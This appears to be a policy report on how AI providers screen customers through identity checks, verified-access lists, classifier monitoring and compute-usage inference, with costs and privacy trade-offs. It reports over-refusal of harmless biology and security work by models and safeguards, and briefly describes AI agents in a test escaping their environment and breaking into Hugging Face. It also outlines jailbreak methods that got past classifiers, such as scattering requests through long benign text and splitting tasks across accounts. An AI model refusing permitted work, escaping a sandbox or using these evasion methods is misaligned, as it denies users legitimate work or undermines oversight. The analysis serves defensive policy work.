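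Nobody has counted how much dangerous use bypasses screened providers, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with any AI company. The evidence is scattered. The South Korean security company Genians has found several indications that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has experimented with models running on its own machines. But the spies and thieves in Anthropic's report went to a lot of trouble to use Claude even though free models were available, so closed models must still offer them some advantage.

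For hacking, 0.3 to 0.8 seems a reasonable guess for *s*. The earlier illustration used 0.8. Using 0.3 instead, with the other factors unchanged, would lower the catch rate from 3.9% to 1.5%.

For any particular ability, *s* also falls over time. Suppose attackers want a new ability at a steady rate for two years after it first appears. Only screened companies offer it for the first six months, so *s* is 1. If half the attackers then switch to downloaded models, *s* averages 0.63 over the two years. Shortening the initial period to three months would lower the average only to 0.56, but if four in five attackers switched after six months, it would fall to 0.4. The catch rate therefore depends less on the length of that period than on how many attackers are willing to switch.

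The gap may matter more for safety than this average suggests. A delay of several months lets defenders use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone can attack with similar models. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because there is no patch to distribute and a model that is capable enough to help an attacker will remain so.

Moonshot, one of the laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying from Claude, also makes the leading open-weight model. If answers taken from Claude did help Moonshot build its models, then failing to catch one customer at sign-up lowered *s* for everybody else. If Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 is right, that effect was small, but outsiders don't have the data to check.

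### Harm without a dangerous customer

Some harm involves no customer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that found unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and got into another company's working network. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI was running the test itself, so there was no customer to check against a list, and the catch-rate formula leaves out such attacks.

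## The June 2026 ban on foreign users and identity checks on AI accounts

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to two AI models based only on who the users were. The ban lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer, American or foreign, could use either model.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that protect critical software.

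On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), says the order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and describes it as a significant new use of that law.

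Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5* reports that the order cited an "unacceptable risk" of use by military intelligence. The two accounts are compatible because that phrase gives a legal ground for the order without explaining the concern behind it.

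Researchers at Amazon found the bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the researchers' report. But even if the bypass was serious, a ban on foreigners was an odd response, because the bypass would have worked just as well for an American hacker.

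The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. This included Mythos, even though Anthropic had chosen its partner organisations itself. Presumably it knew who the partners were but not the nationality of everyone who worked for them.

The government eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to the organisations named in an annex to his letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all American, and quotes a clause that also covers their foreign employees. Access now depended on a user's employer, which Anthropic could check without asking anyone's nationality. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce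 Department had considered "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would end up with somebody else. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The main change to Fable was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Its account of the settlement mentions no new identity check. The government's account was vaguer, with Lutnick describing two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests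 (Fortune, 2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* also attributes the decision to added safeguards.

For Fable, the identity-based ban ended with a safeguard on behaviour that applies to every user. Mythos stayed restricted to chosen organisations.

### How much one case can show

Anthropic didn't know which of its customers were foreign, so it could obey the ban only by treating all of them as foreign. This kept every foreigner from using the models, but it also made every American customer a false positive.

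The ban doesn't show how well a nationality rule would work if the provider had time to prepare. Given a few months, Anthropic could have asked for a passport from everyone who wanted to use Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. The usual identity check would not be enough, because it accepts driver's licences, which generally don't show citizenship. A check on a business establishes the identity of the business and of the person who applied on its behalf, but not the nationality of the thousands of employees who may share its account.

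We also can't tell from this case whether the shutdown prevented any attacks, and the government's motives are disputed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as punishment. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. If the government mainly wanted to stop the bypass, it could have asked for the new classifier first.

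### Passports and selfies

Anthropic sometimes asks users for a photo ID and a selfie. The ID must be a physical document, not a photocopy or digital ID. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the help page gives no specific period for keeping the images.

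Banks identify customers before monitoring them. On consumer accounts, Anthropic often asks for ID only after it sees activity that suggests fraud or abuse, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. Someone whose requests look ordinary may therefore never have to show ID. An earlier version of the help page listed signing up from an unsupported location among the reasons Anthropic might ban an account after verification, so the check may also help enforce its country rule.

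When OpenAI introduced its organisation check in April 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The limit is now one account or organisation per person. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details of a decision. These rules make it harder for a fake applicant to talk a support worker into approving them, and for an honest applicant to correct a mistake.

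### How often remote checks go wrong

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested remote identity checks in two parts, because the software has to determine both whether the document is genuine and whether it belongs to the person in the selfie.

The most recent selfie test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covered systems from 16 vendors, with 1,632 volunteers using ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Three systems failed to match more than half of the genuine users to their own documents, Biometric Update reports, though poor configuration may explain some failures. Biometric Update also reports that in an earlier round, more than half of the systems matched over 99% of genuine users. A provider's choice of vendor therefore greatly affects how many honest customers it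 turns away.

The median system in the recent test was 11 times as likely to accept an impostor demographically similar to the document's owner, for example of the same sex and about the same age, as it was to accept a random stranger. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable error rates against similar impostors. If a system wrongly accepted one random stranger in 10,000, an 11-fold increase would raise that to about one in 900. This is still a small risk, but someone using another person's passport is unlikely to pick one at random.

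Checking the documents themselves seems to be much harder. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes tests of seven systems on genuine and fraudulent documents. One system met the target for rejecting fakes and another met the target for accepting genuine documents, but none met both. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withheld the document error rates from its earlier tests to avoid helping fraudsters. Those tests led it to recommend systems with error rates below 10%, a threshold that a system accepting one fake in 12 would meet. Biometric Update notes that federal identity guidelines now include this recommendation.

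The document test used IDs from Maryland and California and did not name the vendors, so it can't show how well Persona would do with a foreign passport. The results suggest that a passport-and-selfie check would raise *i*, the identification factor in the catch-rate formula, well above its value for a name typed into a form. But *i* would still fall short of 1, mostly because of forged documents and people who let others use their accounts.

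### Verified access for security work

AI companies use stricter checks to decide who may use a model for hacking-related work. Anthropic's generally available models block most such work by default, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Professionals who need more access can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

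| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier doesn't allow |
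| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| US government's role | None stated | None stated | Reviews each application with Anthropic |

For the Red Team tier, an established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile.

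An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that Anthropic may turn away an organisation if it cannot confirm who the organisation is, or if it thinks somebody could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Because these are judgements about risk, an organisation can be turned away without having done anything wrong.

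Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. This weakens the programme's monitoring, since Anthropic will have less data to examine if one of those organisations turns out to be a bad choice of member.

The government's role is largest in the Specialized tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members will move into it. They don't need new approval for current models.

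OpenAI's scheme also had three levels in May 2026, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In one example, the ordinary model refused to write working attack code for a published vulnerability. The version for verified defenders wrote the code but refused to try it on a live system, and the most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, did both. Verified defenders still couldn't get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI therefore checks who its customers are and also limits what even approved customers can do.

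### Lists of approved customers

These programmes, like Lutnick's annex, are lists of approved customers. As with the register of licences that Heim and colleagues described, the provider refuses anyone who isn't on the list, so it turns away a lone attacker with no record unless they can show evidence of legitimate work. A false negative is now a dangerous customer whom the reviewers approve by mistake, such as an employee of a real security firm who also works for criminals.

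Suppose 1,000 dangerous people and 50,000 honest security workers want the restricted capability from one provider. With the illustrative values used earlier, a list of barred customers would stop about 49 of the dangerous people and, after staff cleared the false flags, almost none of the honest workers. Suppose the provider instead approves customers individually, and its reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuse 10% of the honest ones. It would then stop 950 dangerous people but also refuse 5,000 honest workers. Other honest workers might not bother to apply. Nobody has published the real error rates, but individual approval should stop far more dangerous people and also keep out far more honest ones.

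Wrongful refusals can also reduce security. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal, and a defender outside the programme could not use Mythos to do the same. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos without direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a finished result, such as a patch, and can't give the model instructions.

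Repeated applications can also weaken an approved list. Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a document. If a dangerous applicant had an independent 5% chance of approval each time, the chance of being approved at least once in ten applications would be about 40%. The real figure is probably lower if the applicant uses the same name each time, because reviewers can look at the earlier applications.

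An approved list also does not stop dangerous people who use another provider or a downloaded model. If only 30% of dangerous attempts went through providers with such a list, stopping 95% of those would catch 28.5% of all dangerous attempts. That is still more than seven times the 3.9% in the original example, which assumed that 80% of attempts went through providers that screen. Such a list is practical for a capability that few people need, but a developer could hardly ask hundreds of millions of ordinary users to prove their profession.

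### Accounts that change hands

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who was present for it. The owner may later lend or sell the account, or a thief may take it over. The Chinese laboratories accused of copying Claude largely used proxy resellers, so a passport check on every account would not necessarily have revealed them. It would have made the accounts more expensive, though, because under a rule like OpenAI's each one needs a different person or a convincing fake.

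The Cyber Verification Program's rules are meant to make stolen access less useful. Members' API keys have to expire within seven days, and the Defense tier will stop allowing API keys altogether on 15 December 2026. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who used one stolen key for about three weeks, would have lost it after a week at most. Members also need separate approval before they use their access to serve customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let those customers give the model their own instructions. If a member secretly let outsiders use its access, the only sign would be the outsiders' requests.

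## Monitoring what customers do, and what each approach costs

Behaviour monitoring can work even when a provider doesn't know who its customer is. A classifier can block a request for help with a nerve agent whether it comes from a listed company, a thief with a stolen key or a student with no record. In the companies' own tests, monitoring catches most dangerous requests, but it also interrupts a lot of harmless scientific and security work. It probably costs more to run than a list.

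Monitoring takes four main forms.

| Form | What the provider examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Requests and answers, usually one conversation at a time | Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking pieces |
| Account history | One account's requests and flags over weeks or months | Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep, or who start again with a new account |
| Account linking | Payments, timing and connection data across many accounts | Accounts with other companies |
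| Workload inference | The number of rented chips, the hours and the power they use | The purpose of the work |

### Classifiers that read requests and answers

Anthropic's first system used one classifier to check the customer's request and another to check the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain how testers got past it. Some scattered a harmful request through a long harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer. These methods worked because each classifier checked only half of the exchange. Anthropic's newer classifier checks the answer together with the request while the model is still writing, and can stop the answer partway through.

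Having a second language model read everything would be expensive, so Anthropic screens traffic in two stages. The first applies a simple formula to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, which adds almost no computation. In a trial on real traffic, about 5.5% of the traffic scored high enough to go to the second stage, a small language model. The system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

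OpenAI also monitors conversations in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the answer is too dangerous to send. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another classifier tracks the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a separate check runs.

Anthropic tested its new system for a month from 1 December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The original system had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. Most of the fall in refusals may have come from a different threshold rather than the new design, because the original system refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues set it up again for comparison.

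The saving in computing is more clearly due to the design. The new system needs 3.5% as much computing as the older one. If the older system added 23% to the bill, the new one would add about 0.8%.

Some of the queries in the 0.05% were presumably dangerous, so the figure is not a false-positive rate. It also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider that also wanted to catch hackers and copying campaigns would flag more queries and pay more.

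### How much the classifiers catch

Anthropic tested its classifiers by inviting people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

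Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Against the older system, testers had found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts.

This is encouraging but doesn't establish that the new system is stronger. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities rather than one. If attempts were independent, a system with the same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time.

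OpenAI measured the share of dangerous conversations that its monitors flagged, which is closer to a catch rate. The share was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI made the test deliberately hard by including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen. The real rates could be higher, because ordinary criminals may ask more openly, or lower, because skilled ones can adapt to the monitors.

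Outside testing suggests that skilled attackers could do much better than those figures imply. Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see how it labelled each message, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

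OpenAI also tested how useful a jailbreak would be for a whole hacking task. Its best automated jailbreak completed 83% of tasks with blocking turned off, 10% with blocking on, and none after further fixes. The last result applies only to that jailbreak, but the drop from 83% to 10% shows that imperfect monitoring can still help a lot. A serious hacking operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who has to get around the safeguards each time will work slowly.

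### Harmless work that gets blocked

A system with a low average refusal rate can still have a high rate for people whose work resembles misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary chemistry exam questions but 26% of graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes at the same level of protection, so some of the mistakes came from the classifier's limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

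*BioFirewall* (2026) describes an outside test that gave Claude models biological sequences to assess, some for toxins and some harmless. The refusals came from the models themselves.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet refused slightly more of the toxins than Opus did, but nearly six times as many of the harmless sequences. A company that judged its safeguards only by how many dangerous requests they stopped would prefer Sonnet, but biologists would probably complain about having harmless work refused.

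Companies can reduce both kinds of error at once. On OpenAI's test of harmless advanced biology requests, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 1% and GPT-6 Astra about 2%. Astra also responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology prompts, up from 96.1% for GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. OpenAI runs the monitors in addition to these refusals, so its customers may be blocked more often than these figures suggest.

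Anthropic chose a stricter setting for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and concedes that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. A news story, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the company as saying they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier trial, because one session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects.

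*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. The safeguards had a much smaller effect on a broader test of AI agents' work. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 22.0% across all tasks, including those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Sending suspicious requests to a weaker model is a sensible compromise because harmless customers still get an answer, though it may not be good enough.

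A block can also interrupt a job partway through. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude Code could not continue work that the tool had allowed a few days earlier. Anthropic also charges customers for some blocked Fable requests, including those about biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges only for subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest, at least for requests it blocks before the model starts to answer.

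### Following a task across messages and accounts

Someone who wants to break into a company could ask for the whole plan at once, or ask a series of questions that each look reasonable. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks that their source had already divided into three to 13 requests each. They compared these with 583 harmless tasks of the same kind. An AI model wrote the rest of each conversation, including the results of any tools it used.

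In the study, each monitor could flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. With one AI model as the judge, a monitor that read only the latest message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. But a 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a company with millions of customers.

The alarms were also often mistimed. Even the best monitor raised its first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the task in only half of the cases. Most of the other alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no direct harm. An early alarm is better than a late one for preventing an attack, but it is hard to justify banning somebody who hasn't yet asked for anything harmful. A provider could watch the account more closely instead.

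Each task in the test stayed within one conversation. A real attacker can spread the work over time or across several accounts. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught the agent; showing the monitor more history was not enough.

OpenAI similarly monitors accounts. When an account collects enough warning signs, such as repeated attempts to build chains of attack code, software reviews it more thoroughly, and staff sometimes do too. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or ban it. If an account using Astra seems high-risk, OpenAI can also make the model refuse most security work that has both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this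 stricter setting as an addition for users the company has flagged. The setting is a useful step short of a ban, because an honest customer flagged by mistake loses some answers rather than the whole account.

A business that builds a model into its own app can send OpenAI an identifier for each of its users. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the entire app. This works only if the business assigns the identifiers honestly, so a proxy reseller could defeat it.

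Account linking is meant to catch work spread over many accounts. It exposed the Chinese copying campaigns. Anthropic has since built tools that look for coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but its announcement gives no error rate for them. Innocent people can also look coordinated. For example, students in the same class may share a university network and a departmental payment card, and send nearly identical prompts the night before an assignment is due.

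When a customer splits a task between one company's model and a competitor's, neither company can see the whole task. Companies can share warning signs, as Anthropic has begun to do, though that means giving competitors some information about customers.

Customers can also limit what a provider stores. If an organisation has a data-retention exemption, Anthropic has no account history to review, though live classifiers can still check each request. The cloud platform can limit monitoring too. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations that already have a data-retention exemption.

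### What a compute provider can infer from the bill

A compute provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have done from the chips and hours it billed. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% of full speed. Heim and colleagues consider billing records difficult or impossible for customers to falsify, because the provider supplies the machines.

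The total alone doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists signs of large-scale training, including the number of chips, steady use near full speed and how the chips exchange data. Ordinary use of a finished model tends to rise and fall with demand.

Power use is another clue to what a customer is running. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power that a single Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained models, ran finished models or did other work. Their software identified the type of work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the regular step in which a model updates its internal numbers. This measurement is harder for the customer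 to fake than a report from the chip's own software.

A check that is 97% accurate would not be accurate enough to use on every customer, but it could be useful for the largest ones. If a provider examined 500 large customers a year, it would misclassify about 15, and its staff could telephone them all. If it examined a million customers, it would misclassify about 30,000.

A customer could try to disguise training as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to do this, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also tests a classifier against operators who try to deceive it. Heim and colleagues expect most disguises to slow training down, which matters when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a harder case, in which the inspector sees only a data centre's total power use and must find undeclared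 training mixed in with declared work.

A customer could also divide a training run between several providers so that none of them sees a large total. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that this can be detected if each provider can recognise training on its own machines. Somebody would then have to combine the reports and find out that the customers were one organisation, so this monitoring also needs identity checks.

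A provider can use workload inference to identify the few customers it should question seriously about who they are and what they are building. Workload inference can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, because both can use the same chips in the same way.

### Money, delay and wrongful refusals

Classifiers are cheap enough that cost is no longer a good reason for a large developer to go without them, but testing them adds to the expense. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time (measured in Nvidia A100s) to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, which OpenAI can easily afford but a small developer may not be able to.

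Some monitoring is still expensive. OpenAI checks all the work Astra does with tools for signs that the model is misbehaving, at what it calls "significant compute cost". This monitoring covers the model rather than the customer, but monitoring customers' long tasks as closely might cost about as much.

The cost of identity checks is less certain. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) noted that the Commerce Department was still asking companies what its proposed cloud rule would cost them. They also expected that cloud companies would need new ways to collect information about how customers train and secure their models. As with banks, the costs would probably fall hardest on small firms.

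Each approach delays different customers. A list check takes seconds for most customers, and only those it flags have to wait for staff. Monitoring adds no delay at sign-up but can stop a customer in the middle of urgent work. Verified access takes days or weeks to get, and an approved organisation that uses Mythos through another company's cloud waits about five more business days. Such a delay could matter a great deal to a hospital already under attack.

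Wrongly blocking a request usually does much less harm than wrongly refusing a customer, so counting both as "false positives" makes monitoring look worse than it is. A customer whose harmless question is blocked can reword it or use another model, while someone wrongly refused an account loses everything the service offers. The difference is smaller for a toxicologist whose questions trigger the classifier every day.

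Identity checks shut out people who have done nothing suspicious. Some people have no passport or driving licence, and others have one that the software can't read or that has a photo that no longer looks like them. Refugees and poor people are more likely than most to have these problems. The provider could accept other evidence, such as a letter from an employer or school, but it would need staff to check it.

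Nationality checks exclude even people with valid identity documents. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities in June 2026, it could have kept serving Americans, and the government might have felt less pressure to end its ban on foreign users. A provider that collects nationality therefore makes it easier for a government to exclude foreigners, even for reasons unrelated to why the provider collected it.

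Companies may also drop whole groups of customers to save effort, as banks did with firms that send migrants' money home. An AI company that had to investigate every security firm in a high-risk country might serve none of them.

### The privacy objections

The objection to monitoring is that a company reads everybody's conversations to find a few criminals. People tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and businesses paste in unpublished code. A leak of these conversations could do more damage than a leak of names and addresses.

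Companies can answer that software does nearly all the reading. In Anthropic's trial, about one exchange in 18 went beyond the first stage, which only applies a formula to numbers the model had already produced. This answer works well for live classifiers but less well for account history, because the company has to keep conversations to review them later, and staff read some of them.

Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This would reduce what a thief could steal from Anthropic itself. Only organisations with their own cloud storage could use this option, so it wouldn't help private users.

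Even power measurements can reveal confidential information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites work showing that the magnetic field around a chip's power cable can reveal the structure of the neural network running on it. A compute provider doesn't need such detailed measurements to bill a customer, so it could record power use in less detail.

Identity checks end anonymous use, and a dissident or a worker reporting a crime may have good reasons not to give a name. A stolen passport scan is also useful to fraudsters for years. A provider can reduce that risk by deleting the images once it has made a decision, but it then has less to give investigators.

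Foreign governments have a further objection to American checks on cloud customers. Allison and Triolo expected the checks to revive European fears about American surveillance, and they mention French AI experts who warned President Macron about privacy and trade secrets. They suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with one another. The American government would not receive a French company's files by default, but the system would be slow to set up and China would be difficult to include.

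Checking customers' identities and monitoring their conversations is also more intrusive than doing either alone. A conversation log without a name may be hard to connect to anyone, but linked to a passport scan it becomes a record of what a named person was thinking about. A provider can store the two separately and require a formal decision before staff link them, which would protect most users and still allow investigations.

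### Three designs for 10 million customers

This example compares the trade-offs of three designs over a year for the illustrative provider with 10 million customers. As before, 1,000 customers are dangerous and 100 of those are on a list. Another 50,000 are honest security workers or biologists whose requests resemble misuse. Every dangerous customer the provider stops tries once more with a new account. All the figures below are assumptions, some guided by published results.

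**List only.** As in the earlier example, the provider has about a 49% chance of stopping a listed customer on each attempt. The software also flags 50,000 harmless customers, and staff refuse 200 of them. The software costs 5 cents per customer, and staff spend five minutes on each flag at $50 an hour.

**Monitoring only.** On any given account, monitoring has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous customer before they get what they want. This is lower than OpenAI's 80.6% for cybersecurity because real attackers adapt. Computing costs $60 per customer a year, and monitoring adds 2% to that. The increase is larger than the estimated 0.8% because monitoring here covers hacking and copying as well as weapons. Staff spend 20 minutes on each of 10,000 suspicious accounts and wrongly ban 200 harmless customers. The classifiers also block necessary work for 30% of the honest specialists.

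**Light identity checks, with stricter ones for dangerous capabilities.** This design needs monitoring, because only the classifiers keep unapproved customers away from the restricted capabilities. Everyone verifies a phone number, which costs 10 cents per customer and shuts out 0.2% of harmless people. The phone check lets the provider recognise half of the banned customers who return. Of the specialists whose work the classifiers block, 80% apply for verified access, at $100 per application. Reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of these applicants. Every dangerous customer who is still blocked after the second attempt also applies, and reviewers wrongly approve 5% of them.

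| Result after a year | List only | Monitoring only | Identity checks with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous customers stopped at first | 49 | 600 | 600 |
| Still stopped at the end | 24 | 360 | 456 |
| Harmless people refused or banned | 200 | 200 | 20,200 |
| Specialists whose work stays blocked | 0 | 15,000 | 4,200 |
| Total cost | $0.7 million | $12.2 million | $14.4 million |
| Cost per customer | 7 cents | $1.22 | $1.44 |

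The best argument for monitoring is that on its own it stops 15 times as many dangerous customers as the list does, mainly because 900 of the 1,000 aren't on any list. Monitoring also works when a customer uses a borrowed, bought or stolen account.

The best argument for identity checks is their effect on a banned customer's second attempt. With monitoring only, the customer can return unrecognized and have another 40% chance of success, which a phone check lowers to 20%. The design also gives honest specialists a way to get their work done. An investigator would have a phone number to trace, though the table doesn't count arrests as a benefit.

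Identity checks help most when monitoring is weak, so a provider that doubts its classifiers has more reason to check identities. If monitoring stopped 30% of dangerous customers on each account, 90 would still be blocked at the end with monitoring alone and 185 with identity checks as well. If it stopped 90%, the figures would be 810 and 812, because the reviewers' mistaken approvals would cancel nearly all the benefit of the checks.

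The provider could ask everyone for a passport and a selfie instead of a phone number. Suppose this cost $1.50 per customer, shut out 2% of harmless people and let the provider recognise 80% of the banned customers who returned. The provider would then stop 524 dangerous customers instead of 456. Stopping the extra 68 would cost about $14 million, or roughly $200,000 each, and another 180,000 harmless people would lose access. That might be worthwhile if one of the 68 were likely to start an epidemic, but it would be hard to defend for preventing ordinary fraud and hacking.

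If the list and the monitoring made their mistakes independently, adding the list to the third design would stop about 22 more dangerous customers for $0.7 million, or roughly $32,000 each. The phone check and applications cost about $23,000 for each extra customer they stop, so the list is a somewhat worse buy but not a waste of money. If only ten of the 1,000 dangerous customers were on a list, adding the list would stop about two more, at more than $300,000 each.
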